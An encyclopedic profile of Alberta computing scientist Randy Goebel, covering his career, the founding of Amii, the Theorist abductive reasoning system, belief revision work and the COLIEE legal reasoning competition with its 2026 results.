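# Randy Goebel: career, research and public positions of the Alberta computing scientist

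## Education, appointments and the founding of Amii

Randy Goebel is a computing scientist at the University of Alberta in Edmonton, Canada. He is one of four researchers who started what is now the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii), one of Canada's three federally funded AI institutes. Since the 1980s he has worked on getting computers to reason with knowledge that is incomplete or may be wrong. That work began with Theorist, a reasoning system he developed with colleagues at the University of Waterloo from 1984. It later included COLIEE, a competition he co-founded in legal reasoning by computers, and research on AI systems that can explain their outputs.

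According to the University of Alberta's *Randy Goebel, PhD*, he is professor of computing science and adjunct in the Department of Medicine, and he chairs the steering committee of the university's research collaboration with the Chinese company Huawei. Engineers and Geoscientists BC listed the same two academic posts in his speaker's biography for a March 2024 talk. He is a Fellow at Amii, meaning a researcher whose work the institute funds, and Amii's *Randy Goebel* lists him as principal investigator of the university's xAI Lab. The university's timetable for autumn 2026 lists him as lecturing twice a week, until 8 December, in a course on set theory, logic and proof by induction. A course on topics in artificial intelligence follows in January 2027.

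### The ideas behind the work

Amii describes Goebel's field as "non-deductive reasoning". Knowledge representation means expressing knowledge in a form, often logic, from which a system can draw conclusions. For example, a program might contain the rule that a car with a flat battery will not start. Given the fact that the battery is flat, the program can deduce that the car will not start, and this conclusion must be true if the premises are. Given only the fact that the car will not start, the program can guess that the battery is flat, but an empty tank would also explain the failure. Mechanics and doctors use this kind of non-deductive reasoning, called abduction, when they work from an observation to hypotheses that would explain it.

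Logicians call reasoning non-monotonic when a new fact can overturn an earlier conclusion. Everyday reasoning works this way, but ordinary deductive logic does not. For example, a program that assumes a car will start today because it started yesterday must drop that conclusion when told that the headlights were on all night. Belief revision is the related problem of changing a set of beliefs to keep it consistent when new information arrives. It is hard because several beliefs may together have produced the contradiction, and logic alone does not determine which one to give up.

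Explainable AI (XAI) is research on systems that can give people usable reasons for their outputs. A logic-based program can list the premises it used, but a neural network computes its answer from a very large number of learned numerical weights, and that calculation produces no comparable list.

### Regina, Vancouver and Waterloo

Goebel earned a bachelor's degree in computer science at the University of Regina in 1974, a master's in computing science at the University of Alberta in 1977 and a doctorate at the University of British Columbia in 1985. His older personal page, *R.G. (Randy) Goebel*, lists the same three years.

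His doctoral thesis, *A logic data model for the machine representation of knowledge* (1985), presents DLOG, a system meant to combine the strengths of database management and artificial intelligence. It linked the two through logic programming, in which a program consists of facts and rules and running it means proving something from them. DLOG had a language for stating knowledge and a proof procedure that also answered queries. Goebel tried it out on the requirements for British Columbia's bachelor's degree in computer science. DLOG held a compact description of the requirements, which was used to specify a student's programme and to choose among the permitted options. Degree regulations, like the statutes he worked on decades later, are written rules that somebody has to apply to particular cases.

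Goebel joined the Waterloo faculty before finishing his doctorate. His profiles do not date the appointment, but the proceedings of the 1984 Canadian AI conference, from Canada's society for AI research (CSCSI, 1984), list him on the programme committee with a Waterloo affiliation. Jonathan Schaeffer, who later led the work on the checkers program Chinook, was then a doctoral student at Waterloo. On a University of Alberta page, *About Me*, he recalls that he had followed advice to keep away from games and had spent two unrewarding years on operating systems. Goebel, "a new faculty member", told him to get the degree, since nobody would care afterwards what topic had earned it. Schaeffer went back to chess and took up a post at Alberta in January 1984, so Goebel had probably arrived at Waterloo by 1983.

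### The move to Alberta, and the posts abroad

Goebel joined the University of Alberta in 1987 and became a full professor in 1994, according to *University Staff*, the university's official list for 2003–04. Smillie's *Some Reflections on Computing and Computing Science at the University of Alberta* (2014) also gives 1987 as the year he arrived.

Goebel became chair of the Department of Computing Science in 1998, according to the University of Alberta's *Department History*. Work on a new building began that year, and it opened in June 2001. Smillie's roster lists 26 academics who joined the department from 1999 through 2003, including Robert Holte, Michael Bowling, Dale Schuurmans and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. In 2014, 22 of the department's 41 academic staff were from that group. A chair does not hire alone, and the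 province paid for some of this growth.

Goebel's chairmanship was interrupted during the academic year 2003–04, when Paul Sorenson and then Renée Elio served as acting chair. He returned in 2004, and Schaeffer succeeded him in 2005, though Schaeffer's own page dates the handover to 2004. *Dr Randy Goebel*, an item in the newsletter Research Money, mentions a sabbatical in Kuala Lumpur that fits this gap. During the sabbatical he worked on a joint project of the Malaysian government, Multimedia University and the software firm Net-linx.

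Goebel's post in Kuala Lumpur was one of several abroad. The university's page lists faculty appointments at the University of Tokyo, Multimedia University and Hokkaido University in Sapporo. It also lists research visits to Japan's National Institute of Informatics, to DFKI, the German research centre for AI, and to NICTA, Australia's national institute for information technology, now Data61. Exact years are missing for nearly all of these. iCORE's *about secretariat*, a staff page written in or after September 2006, lists Tokyo, DFKI, NICTA and Malaysia, along with visits to Fujitsu's laboratories and to ICOT, the institute behind Japan's Fifth Generation project, which set out to build computers for logic programming. That page doesn't mention Hokkaido or the National Institute of Informatics, so they probably came later.

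### iCORE and Alberta Innovates

That staff page belonged to the informatics Circle of Research Excellence (iCORE), a funding body that the Government of Alberta set up in October 1999 and Goebel later led. iCORE described its principle as "exceptional people produce exceptional results". It paid for research chairs in computing and neighbouring fields at Alberta universities, and each chair built a team. Under its first president, Brian Unger, it funded 17 chairs and professors, whose teams came to more than 500 people in 2005, according to the University of Calgary's *Brian W. Unger*. Two provincial ministries together gave it a little over $12.6 million a year, according to the Government of Alberta's *University of Lethbridge Provost named chair of research body* (2006).

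Goebel replaced Unger as president and chief executive on 1 January, most likely in 2005, on secondment from his professorship. The Research Money notice calls him chair of his department, a post he no longer held a year later. However, Unger's page lists Unger as in charge through 2005, which would point to January 2006. The government's release quotes Goebel as president on 5 January 2006, which is consistent with either year.

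iCORE funded chairs in Goebel's own department for Schaeffer, from 2001, and for Sutton, in reinforcement learning. The Government of Alberta's *Alberta universities taking the lead in information science* (2003) presented Sutton's chair as a gain for the university's new machine learning centre. Both awards date from Unger's presidency, so Goebel helped bring Sutton to Edmonton as a department chair and colleague but did not approve the funding.

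iCORE ended in a merger. Along with two other bodies, Alberta Ingenuity and the Alberta Research Council, it went into a new corporation called Alberta Innovates – Technology Futures, as Research Money's *Dr Peter Hackett* reported. By the account in Devex's *Alberta Innovates*, the province created four such corporations in January 2010 and combined them into a single agency in November 2016. BetaKit's *Alberta Innovates to name Dr. Mike Mahon as permanent CEO* describes today's Alberta Innovates as a government agency that supports research and innovation through funding programmes. Goebel was at some point its chief scientist and chair of its Academy. The university's page puts no years to either post, but neither can be earlier than 2010, when the name came into use.

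He then moved into university administration. In 2020 he held two associate vice-president posts, one for research and innovation and one for academic matters, according to his ECAI 2020 conference biography, *Randy Goebel*. He also co-chaired the university's precision health programme and a radiopharmaceutical collaboration with Alberta Health Services. He no longer holds any of these positions.

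### How a provincial research centre became Amii

Amii began as an application for money from the Alberta Ingenuity Fund, an endowment that the Alberta government funded with $500 million in 2000. According to the regional development agency Edmonton Global, one of the fund's early programmes was a competition to set up research groups in promising fields. Schaeffer writes that in 2001 he was one of four co-applicants who made the case for machine learning. They won, and Greiner (2002) announced the result to the data-mining community on 16 October 2002 in *Alberta Ingenuity Centre for Machine Learning*. The new centre would start with bioinformatics and interactive entertainment, including computer games, and it was recruiting at nearly every level from master's students to endowed chairs.

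Schaeffer does not name his co-applicants, but Amii's 2022 invitation to meet the founders over coffee, *Machine Learning Excellence*, lists them as Goebel, Russell Greiner, Robert Holte and Schaeffer. *Russell Greiner*, from Canada's computer science association, CS-Can/Info-Can, credits the founding to Greiner and three colleagues, and Amii's *Origin Story* refers to four co-founding members at the university. All four were professors in the same department. Schaeffer arrived in 1984, Goebel in 1987, Greiner in 1997 and Holte in 2001, the year of the application.

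Goebel and the other three co-founders proposed a university research centre, not a start-up, and persuaded a government fund to pay for it. Amii describes the original centre as a joint effort of the province and the university. None of the accounts singles out Goebel as the originator, and there is no good basis for dividing the credit among the four, though he also chaired the department where the centre was formed.

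In 2006 ASTech gave the centre as a whole an award for outstanding leadership in Alberta technology. ASTech's citation, *Alberta Ingenuity Centre For Machine Learning (AICML)*, mentions software for finding brain tumours in MRI scans and a commercial poker program, so both of the original research areas had produced software.

The institute's name changed twice. When Alberta Innovates absorbed the Ingenuity Fund, "Ingenuity" became "Innovates" and the initials AICML stayed the same. The institute introduced its present name on 16 November 2016, when it was still a group of researchers at the University of Alberta and other institutions (Amii, 2016). In 2017 Amii became a separate not-for-profit organisation with offices in downtown Edmonton and joined the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy, the federal programme that also supports institutes in Montreal and Toronto. The province had paid most of the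 cost until the federal government began contributing substantial sums. Kirk Rockwell, then Amii's chief operating officer, told Edmonton Global that Alberta Innovates had put in $40 million before that point, and that the institute could not have kept its people without the money. About twenty years after its founding, Amii was funding 28 Fellows in Alberta and eight research chairs elsewhere in western Canada, together nine times the original four.

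### Editorial work and out-of-date profiles

Goebel is one of three series editors of *Lecture Notes in Artificial Intelligence*, with Wolfgang Wahlster and Zhi-Hua Zhou, according to Springer's *About this book series* page as of April 2024. The series began in 1988 and consists mostly of conference and workshop proceedings. Much of the field's literature is published in proceedings, so the series editors have some say over which meetings get a permanent record.

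He also edits individual volumes. The bibliography dblp lists him as first editor of *Trustworthy Federated Learning* (2023), on methods for training a shared model without pooling data. Another bibliographic database lists, under the name *Randy Goebel*, the November 2025 proceedings of a workshop on using language models for knowledge representation and reasoning. The same database lists at least 210 papers by him between 1983 and 2025.

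Biographical pages about Goebel differ, and some of their details are out of date. Amii's profile still lists him as a member of its board of directors, but the board list in Amii's *Office of the CEO* did not include him in March 2026. Creative Destruction Lab, a start-up programme, still lists him as associate vice-president on its page *Randy Goebel*. A 2020 conference biography places him on DFKI's scientific advisory board, an advisory board for the Japanese research programme CREST and the steering committee of the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy, but these positions may have lapsed since. The source for his advisory role at the legal technology company ROSS Intelligence is an announcement from November 2017. Amii's profile gives the number of students and postdoctoral researchers he has supervised as "more than 85" in one paragraph and "more than 50" in the next. Neither figure is dated,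 but the lower one is presumably left over from an earlier version.

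## Theorist: a program that reasons from assumptions

Goebel worked on Theorist at Waterloo with David Poole and Romas Aleliunas. Theorist is both a way of using logic and the programs that implement it. A user tells the program what is certain and what it may assume, and the program looks for assumptions that would explain an observation. Early applications included finding faults in circuits and working out what mistakes a student was making.

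### Logic that takes nothing back

In deductive logic, conclusions are never withdrawn, but in everyday reasoning people have to withdraw some of theirs because they rarely have complete information. Brewka, Niemelä and Truszczyński explain in *Nonmonotonic Reasoning* (2007) that people assume the world is normal, which is sensible but sometimes wrong.

By 1984 several researchers had proposed new kinds of logic to deal with this. Raymond Reiter's default logic of 1980, for example, added rules that allow a conclusion as long as nothing known contradicts it. In an online history of Theorist, Poole recalls that the Waterloo group thought there had to be something simpler and more intuitive. They wanted to keep classical logic and make the assumptions inside it. Poole calls this history his "personal story" and expects that Goebel and Aleliunas would tell it differently.

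Poole set out the reasoning behind the idea a few years later in *A methodology for using a default and abductive reasoning system*. He conjectured that classical logic is perfectly good for representing common sense. He thought it was a mistake to assume that using logic must mean deducing things from what one already knows.

### The definition, and a bird called Tweety

A Theorist user supplies a set of facts, F, and a set of possible hypotheses, H. The hypotheses can be general, with variables that stand for any individual. Given a statement g, the program looks for a set D of instances of hypotheses from H that meets two conditions:

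- F ∪ D ⊨ g, meaning that the facts and the assumptions together entail g.
- F ∪ D is consistent, meaning that the facts and the assumptions do not contradict each other.

Any such D is an explanation of g. *On the Comparison of Theories* (Poole, 1985) gives this definition and compares D to a scientific theory. The comparison is limited because a scientist has to think of the hypotheses, while Theorist only selects from those the user supplies.

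Poole's first example is about birds, and it works the same way if a penguin replaces the paper's emu. The facts are that Tweety is a bird, that all penguins are birds and that no penguin flies. The only hypothesis is "if x is a bird, x flies". To explain "Tweety flies", the program substitutes Tweety for x and assumes "if Tweety is a bird, Tweety flies". Together with the fact that Tweety is a bird, this entails that Tweety flies. The assumption is consistent with the facts, so it counts as an explanation.

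Now the user adds the fact that Tweety is a penguin. F alone then entails that Tweety does not fly, so the old assumption contradicts F and fails the consistency condition. "Tweety flies" no longer has an explanation. The general hypothesis stays in H and still applies to other birds.

The program is no longer allowed to make the assumption, but the logic has not changed, and the step from the assumption to "Tweety flies" is still valid.

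### A car that will not start

The same definition covers diagnosis. Suppose the facts are that a car does not start if its battery is dead or its tank is empty, and that a car with a dead battery has no lights. The hypotheses are "the battery is dead" and "the tank is empty". The driver observes that the car does not start.

A dead battery and an empty tank each entail the observation and are consistent with the facts, so the program has two competing explanations. The driver then sees that the lights work. Once this is added to the facts, a dead battery contradicts them, so an empty tank is the only explanation left.

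A slightly larger example shows how quickly explanations multiply. Jackson (1989), in *Applications of nonmonotonic logic to diagnosis*, considered a car that will not start and has a dead radio. A flat battery would explain both symptoms, an empty tank only the engine and a disconnected radio only the radio. These three hypotheses can be combined in eight ways, counting the empty set, and five of the combinations explain both symptoms. Only two of the five are interesting, the flat battery alone and the empty tank together with the disconnected radio, because the other three include faults not needed to explain the symptoms.

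Jackson objected that Theorist could not exclude such redundant explanations and tended to "maximize abnormality". The criticism was fair for the original definition, which allows any consistent set of assumptions that explains the observations. Poole's *A methodology for using a default and abductive reasoning system* adds the requirement that explanations contain no redundant hypotheses.

### Explaining and predicting

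Explaining the engine's failure starts from something the driver has already seen, whereas nobody has seen Tweety fly and the question is whether to expect it. Poole (1989), in *Explanation and Prediction*, argues that these are different tasks and need different rules. If the opposite of a prediction can also be explained, that is a reason to doubt the prediction. It doesn't matter whether the opposite of an observation could have been explained, since the opposite did not happen.

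Explaining and predicting also call for different assumptions. In an example from Poole's companion paper, a patient called Randy has a bent leg. A broken leg would explain it, and since broken legs are typically sore, the system should predict that Randy's leg is sore. A brain tumour typically causes headaches, but the system should not predict a headache, because nothing suggests a tumour. Poole therefore divided hypotheses into defaults and conjectures. A default, read as "typically", may be used for both explaining and predicting, while a conjecture, read as "possibly", may be used only for explaining. This division also answered another of Jackson's complaints, that treating a fault as a default seems to mean that the fault is normally present.

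Prediction becomes harder when defaults conflict. In a well-known example, Dick is both a Quaker and a Republican. Quakers are typically doves and Republicans are typically hawks, but nobody can be both. Both doves and hawks are typically politically motivated. Poole considered four policies:

- Predict either that Dick is a dove or that Dick is a hawk, choosing freely.
- Predict neither, nor anything that depends on one of them.
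- Predict that Dick is one or the other, and whatever follows in both cases.
- Treat the conflict as an error in the knowledge base and ask the user to fix it.

Poole preferred the third, under which the system predicts that Dick is politically motivated without deciding which side Dick is on. It predicts only what follows from every maximal consistent set of assumptions. This policy is cautious and can require the program to examine many combinations of assumptions before answering.

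### Abductive and consistency-based diagnosis

Reiter published a different logical theory of diagnosis in 1987, the same year as the main Theorist chapter. It starts from a description of how a device works when nothing is wrong. A diagnosis is a smallest set of components such that, if all the others are working normally, the description is consistent with the observations.

Jackson illustrates it with a full adder, a circuit of five logic gates that adds three binary digits. Given 1, 0 and 1, it should output a sum digit of 0 and a carry of 1. Suppose it outputs a sum of 1 and a carry of 0. The wrong sum means at least one of the two exclusive-or gates, X1 and X2, is faulty. The wrong carry means at least one of X1, the and-gate A2 and the or-gate O1 is faulty. A diagnosis has to include a gate from each group, so there are three diagnoses with no unnecessary gates: X1 alone, X2 with A2,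 or X2 with O1.

Reiter's approach doesn't require knowing how a gate behaves when it breaks. Theorist's diagnoses, by contrast, have to entail the symptoms, so the user must supply rules that lead from faults to their effects. For this reason, Theorist's approach is called abductive and Reiter's is called consistency-based. Which is more useful depends on what people know about the device and what they want from the diagnosis. Jackson notes that complete descriptions of complex devices are seldom available, and that "something wrong with the patient's heart" is not much of a medical diagnosis. For cheap electronic parts, though, knowing which ones to replace is often enough.

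Rules about effects can also describe how faults interact. Lucas (1998) gives the example of two causes that together hide a symptom. Abductive theories can represent this, but the older "set-covering" approach in its original form could not.

Poole showed in 1988 that one can turn abductive diagnosis into consistency-based diagnosis by adding a statement that the listed causes are the only ones. In the car example, the added statement is that a car that does not start has either a dead battery or an empty tank. Reiter's method then gives the same two diagnoses as Theorist. Poole's result covered only simple statements without variables and causes that do not run in a circle, and he describes the general case as unfinished.

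### Choosing between explanations

When several explanations pass both tests, the definition gives no reason to choose one. In a 1985 paper, Poole proposed preferring the most specific. Suppose "emus don't fly" is itself only a default, and Edna is an emu. One explanation supports "Edna flies", because birds typically fly, and another supports "Edna does not fly", because emus typically don't. Poole compares them by asking which rules would still apply if less were known. If we knew only that Edna is a bird, the rule about birds would apply and the rule about emus would not. The reverse cannot happen, because every emu is a bird. The rule about emus is therefore more specific, so Poole prefers the explanation that Edna does not fly.

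With this method, nobody has to rewrite the rule about birds each time they think of an exception. But it cannot settle Dick's case, because neither Quakers nor Republicans are a subclass of the other. Poole's paper also includes an artificial example in which the method gives an answer that seems unintuitive.

Goebel also worked on how to choose between explanations. In a 1987 paper, he and Scott Goodwin applied Theorist's approach to planning, where a program has to assume that most things stay as they are while it acts. Such assumptions can produce strange explanations, such as a loaded gun becoming unloaded while nobody touched it. Neufeld and Poole write in *Towards solving the multiple extension problem* (dated 2013 but written at Waterloo in the 1980s) that Goebel and Goodwin used the persistence of facts over time to pick out the intended explanation.

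Neufeld and Poole proposed ranking explanations by probability. Their program develops several partial explanations at once, always working next on the one with the highest score. Because adding an assumption can never raise an explanation's score, the first complete explanation the program finds is the most likely, and it need not work out the unlikely ones in full. A prototype handled the full adder and some small medical problems. The method needs someone to supply the probabilities, and calculating with them usually requires further assumptions, such as that components fail independently. Neufeld and Poole suggested treating these assumptions as defaults too, to be dropped when better information is available.

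In a 1990 paper on abductive diagnosis, Goebel and Dekang Lin combined probability with causal knowledge and classifications. Goebel also worked with Abdul Sattar on selecting better theories using "crucial literals", statements on which competing explanations disagree. Checking one can eliminate an explanation, as looking at the lights does in the car example. Poole later developed probabilistic Horn abduction and then the Independent Choice Logic, both of which attach probabilities to the assumptions themselves.

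### Checking consistency, and the work with Furukawa

Every explanation must pass the consistency test, but no program can carry out that test reliably in full first-order logic. A theorem prover will eventually find a contradiction between the facts and assumptions if there is one, but if there isn't, it may search forever, and there is no general way to know when to stop. Poole acknowledged this in 1985. Small problems like the car avoid it because they have a finite number of cases to check, but that number grows quickly. Jackson also cites a proof that finding explanations is intractable in general if one hypothesis can cancel the effects of another.

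One response was to restrict the language, which Goebel worked on with Koichi Furukawa of ICOT, the Fifth Generation institute in Tokyo. The group had written Theorist in Prolog, a logic programming language that cannot derive a contradiction from its ordinary rules. Using full first-order logic instead would require a much more powerful theorem prover. As a compromise, Goebel, Furukawa and Poole (1986), in *Using definite clauses and integrity constraints*, kept Prolog's rules but set some aside as integrity constraints, which describe situations that must not occur. A set of hypotheses is unacceptable if it violates one of them.

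This did not remove the theoretical limit, because Prolog programs can also run for ever, but it made a simple theory-forming program possible without a full theorem prover. The paper used the method to recast rule-based systems like MYCIN, a medical program from Stanford.

Furukawa also worked on a Japanese counterpart to Theorist. *A Consideration about a Hypothesis-Based Reasoning System* (Kunihuji, Turumaki and Furukawa, 1986) describes a program that arranges its hypotheses in a hierarchy, which Theorist did not do. When several explanations remain, the program prompts the user for new observations. Goebel and Furukawa were still collaborating in 1996, when they published together on concept learning, and in 2019 Goebel co-wrote a biographical essay about Furukawa.

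### Who did what

Most of the theory is Poole's. He was the sole author of the first Theorist paper in 1984 and of the papers on specificity, on explanation and prediction, and on the two kinds of diagnosis. Poole says that the first program began one night in Waterloo's Grad Club, when he claimed that an interpreter would be easy to write in Prolog, and that by the next morning there was one that ran most of the standard examples. He later wrote the compilers.

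Poole, Goebel and Aleliunas introduced the system as a whole in the chapter *Theorist* (1987), which they had submitted in September 1985. They present a Prolog prototype and use it to argue that diagnosis, default reasoning and a kind of learning can share one mechanism. Aleliunas also worked on the mathematics of probability, and Neufeld and Poole drew on that work for their ranking method.

Goebel contributed most clearly to Theorist's link with logic programming and to its later development. He was first author of the paper on integrity constraints, and he and Poole wrote two others on extending or repairing Prolog. After moving to Alberta, he continued the work with new colleagues and distributed a version of Theorist with a graphical interface. Judging by the published record, Poole has a stronger claim than Goebel to the idea of reasoning within classical logic from a user's list of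 hypotheses.

### Belief revision and scheduling

Theorist determines which assumptions are acceptable given the current facts. It is not a theory of how someone should change their beliefs, as Poole said explicitly. Goebel worked on that problem from the 1990s with Aditya Ghose, Abhaya Nayak and others.

Suppose a driver believes that the battery is good and the tank is full, then learns that one of these beliefs must be false. A method that picks one to give up might discard the belief about the battery. If the driver later finds that the tank is empty, there is no longer any reason to doubt the battery, but the method has already discarded that belief. In *Iterated Belief Change* (Ghose, Hadjinian and colleagues, 2004), Goebel and four co-authors argue that most theories overlook problems of this kind because they treat revision as a single step. Their framework keeps all the possible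 outcomes of each revision, so the driver could return to believing that the battery is good. It represents beliefs in a form of default logic and satisfies most of the AGM postulates, the standard conditions for rational belief change. Its drawback is that the number of outcomes can grow with each revision.

Scheduling involves a similar conflict. A hospital rota must meet certain requirements, such as a nurse on every shift, but cannot satisfy every wish. The requirements are like Theorist's facts, and the wishes are like its hypotheses. A good rota satisfies as many wishes as it consistently can. Goebel and his co-authors explored this connection between default reasoning and conflicting constraints in papers from 1995 and 1999. In 1999, he and Qi Zhao also published algorithms for staff scheduling with "soft" constraints, which a schedule may break if necessary. Amii mentions high school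 timetabling as another application.

An undated profile from PIMS, a Canadian mathematics institute, says that his work on belief revision in scheduling and web mining was "now having industrial impact", without naming a company or product. Many of his later scheduling papers, listed by dblp, instead give approximation algorithms, with a proven limit on how far the resulting schedule can be from the best one.

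### The 1998 textbook

Goebel and Poole worked together again, with Alan Mackworth, on the textbook *Computational Intelligence*, which Oxford University Press published in January 1998. The book defines its subject as the design of intelligent agents, meaning systems that act in an environment (Poole, Mackworth and Goebel, 1998). They wrote it for advanced undergraduates and graduate students and did not expect them to have studied logic.

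The book begins with a very restricted logic and simple agents, and adds to the logic only when a harder task requires it, whereas many introductions to AI survey one application after another. Poole had argued for the same approach in his Theorist papers, where he wanted to see how far a small set of tools would go before adding more. Three examples run through the book: a delivery robot, an assistant for diagnosing faults and a program that finds information. The book includes complete Prolog implementations that students can run. The authors accepted that their approach left out some subjects, including the details of computer vision and low-level robot control.

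## COLIEE: testing machines on legal questions

Since 2014 Goebel has worked on legal reasoning mainly through the Competition on Legal Information Extraction and Entailment (COLIEE), a yearly contest. He founded it with Ken Satoh, then a professor at Japan's National Institute of Informatics. Teams build programs that find the relevant law and work out what it entails, meaning what follows from it. Theorist likewise required its assumptions to entail an observation. Goebel told Amii (2019) that law was an early target for AI because the people who write it try to be precise in ordinary language.

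### Origins and organisers

Goebel says Satoh was so frustrated with trying to apply AI to law that he took a law degree at the University of Tokyo while working full-time as a professor. Satoh then failed the Japanese bar exam five times. Goebel says COLIEE came out of Satoh's "frustration at the way the bar exams were administered", and the two decided to turn bar exam questions into a test for programs. Satoh has since passed the exam.

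Amii's article adds that Goebel led a team whose program "passed the exams in 2017", which is an overstatement. The bar exam has essay and multiple-choice parts and covers constitutional, criminal and commercial law, among other subjects. COLIEE's bar exam questions are single statements about the Civil Code, which a program marks as true or false. A later post by Ayotte and Goebel (2020), *Amii's LIDI Project*, says only that the system is "on the road toward" beating the exam.

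According to JURISIN, a workshop on law and computing that has often hosted the contest, it was first held in 2014. Satoh's *COLIEE2026 Call for Participation* (2026) lists seven organisers. Goebel, Mi-Young Kim and Calum Kwan are at the University of Alberta. The other four work in Japan: Yoshinobu Kano, Masaharu Yoshioka, Hiroaki Yamada and Satoh, who is now at the Center for Juris-informatics.

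### The tasks

COLIEE began with two tasks on Japanese statutes and added two on Canadian cases in 2018. The 2026 edition had these four and a pilot:

- In Task 1, a program reads a Canadian court decision from which the organisers have removed the citations, and must find the cases that the judge cited. The 2026 test had 400 decisions and 1,848 candidate cases. Most of the cases come from the Federal Court of Canada.
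- In Task 2, a program receives a conclusion from a new decision and the text of an earlier case. It must pick out the paragraph or paragraphs of the earlier case that entail the conclusion.
- In Task 3, a program receives a bar exam statement and must find the articles of the Japanese Civil Code that settle whether it is true. Since 2026 it must also answer yes or no.
- In Task 4, the organisers supply the relevant articles and the program only answers yes or no.
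- In the pilot, a program reads the undisputed facts of a Japanese tort case, a civil claim over harm, along with both sides' arguments. It predicts whether the court found a tort and which arguments the court accepted. Yamada led this part, according to Tokyo Metropolitan University's *COLIEE2026*.

Kim, Goebel and colleagues (2024) point out that search alone cannot solve Task 2. Because the earlier case is relevant as a whole, many of its paragraphs concern the right subject without supporting the conclusion.

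### From article to answer

*Task 4* (Kano, 2024) gives a sample statement about sales. In simpler terms, it says that a seller and a buyer may agree to exclude the seller's warranty, but that the seller remains liable for any rights the seller gave to a third party.

The relevant law is Article 572 of the Civil Code, under which a seller who has excluded the warranty is still liable for facts that the seller knew and did not disclose, and for rights that the seller created for or transferred to a third party. Suppose a farmer gives a neighbour the right to cross a field, then sells the field under a contract that excludes all warranties. The farmer is still liable to the buyer for the neighbour's right of way.

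To answer correctly, a program has to check both halves of the statement. The first half holds because the article presupposes that the parties can exclude the warranty. The second half matches the exception for rights given to others, so the answer is yes. If the statement were that the seller *is* released from liability for such rights, the article would contradict it and the answer would be no. The two versions differ by a single "not", so a program that only counts shared words can hardly tell them apart.

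The task concerns civil law, though popular accounts such as Winsome Marketing's *AI Can Read Every Law Ever Written* and Red Sky Alliance's *Can AI Think Like a Judge?* describe it as deciding whether somebody broke the law. The statement about warranties has no defendant, and the Civil Code governs dealings between private individuals. Criminal guilt falls under the Penal Code, which is not part of COLIEE. In an Amii article on the 2022 contest, Goebel gives the example of a man who pushes a woman out of the way of a car and damages her expensive kimono. The question is whether he is liable for the damage. The pilot task, which comes closest to judging a case, also concerns civil liability.

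### Results in 2017, 2025 and 2026

Ten teams took part in 2017, according to *Overview of COLIEE 2017* (2017). They submitted 17 sets of answers for finding articles and 20 for the yes/no task. By 2022 there were 25 teams.

Two competing teams have published detailed accounts of the 2026 results. *NOWJ@COLIEE 2026* (Ngo, Le and colleagues, 2026) comes from a team based mainly in Hanoi, and *Cross-Architecture LLM Ensembles* (Alshehri, Bencomo and Atapour-Abarghouei, 2026) comes from a Durham University team that competed as DU. The table gives the best official scores. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision, the share of a program's selections that are right, with recall, the share of the right items that it found.

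| 2026 task | Measure | Best score | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: find the cited cases | F1 | 0.422 | NOWJ |
| 2: find the entailing paragraphs | F1 | 0.490 | IAI |
| 3: find articles and answer yes or no | Accuracy of answers | 95.1% (78 of 82) | NOWJ |
| 4: answer yes or no from given articles | Accuracy | 96.3% (79 of 82) | DU |
| Pilot: predict whether the court found a tort | Accuracy | 72.7% | JNLP |
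| Pilot: predict the accepted arguments | F1 | 0.682 | TortNLP4 |

Task 1 drew 54 submissions from 22 teams, and Task 4 drew 33 from 11. In 2025 the best F1 on Task 1 was 0.335, so systems became noticeably better at finding precedents within a year, although the test cases changed. KIS, Kano's team, won Task 4 in 2025. It showed a Japanese language model a few solved examples before each question.

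The rules for Tasks 3 and 4 in 2026 allowed only openly available models released before 15 July 2025, to keep the test questions out of the models' training data. DU's winning system for Task 4 combined the votes of models from the DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen families. On 258 older exam questions, the best single model got 84.9% right and the combined system got 93.0%. Voting helped because models from different families tended to make different mistakes.

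DU's system got three of the 82 test questions wrong. On two of them, most of the models misread an exception beginning "provided that" as cancelling the main rule. On the third, every model missed the difference between "all" and "any". The test was so small that a single answer separated first place from the next team.

A system can also score well on answers but select articles poorly. NOWJ's best system for Task 3 answered 78 questions correctly and found every relevant article, but its score for article selection implies that only about 5% of the articles it returned were relevant. A lawyer checking an answer would have to work out which article mattered. JNLP answered 74 questions correctly and selected articles far more precisely.

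Small changes in a model's instructions can greatly affect its score. On Task 4, NOWJ's DeepSeek model got 72 answers right when given solved examples. With strict step-by-step instructions and no examples, the same model got 41, no better than chance. On Task 2, DU told its models to choose one paragraph per case, but the test cases had nearly three correct paragraphs on average. When the team allowed several choices after the contest, its F1 rose from 0.343 to 0.555, above the official winner's score.

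### The Alberta team's entries

Goebel's laboratory also competes in COLIEE. In October 2017 he hoped to turn its program into a tool for lawyers within five years, according to The Gateway's *U of A professor working on AI program to help judges* (2017). The team's 2021 system combined BM25, a formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query, with a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. Kim, Juliano Rabelo and Goebel described the system in a paper listed by COLIEE.

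Alberta won one of the four tasks in 2022, and NeuralMind, Hokkaido University and Shizuoka University won the other three. Yoshioka works at Hokkaido and Kano at Shizuoka, so three of the four winners, including Alberta, came from organisers' universities. There is no sign that this gave them an advantage.

In 2023, Alberta's programs for finding articles relied on word matching. The best of them had an F2 of 0.570, according to COLIEE's published results. F2 is a measure like F1 that gives more weight to recall. A word-matching program from another team, LLNTU, scored 0.639. In 2026, Alberta answered 75 of 82 questions correctly on Task 4 and placed fifth of 11 teams. It also placed fifth on Task 2, with an F1 of 0.425.

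### Three kinds of legal reasoning

In 2025, Goebel and colleagues published "LLMs for legal reasoning: A unified framework and future perspectives" in *Computer Law & Security Review*. The paper builds on the competition and, as Red Sky Alliance explains, divides legal reasoning into three kinds.

Case-based reasoning means comparing a new case with earlier ones and deciding whether the similarities justify the same outcome. Rule-based reasoning means applying a written law to the facts. If theft requires an intention to keep the property permanently, for example, a court has to decide whether the accused had that intention. Abductive reasoning, which Theorist performs, here means looking for the most plausible account of what happened. If a man was found holding a knife, for instance, the question is whether he stabbed the victim or there is another explanation.

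The paper's title describes it as a framework and a discussion of future work. Red Sky Alliance also describes an experiment in which AI systems handled cases and rules to some extent but consistently failed at abduction. It doesn't name the models or give their scores or the number of questions, so this is weak evidence about what any particular model can do.

COLIEE's results cannot settle the matter either. Tasks 3 and 4 test rule-based reasoning. Tasks 1 and 2 test whether a program can find precedents and their relevant passages, which is only part of arguing from a case. None of the four main tasks requires a program to establish the facts.

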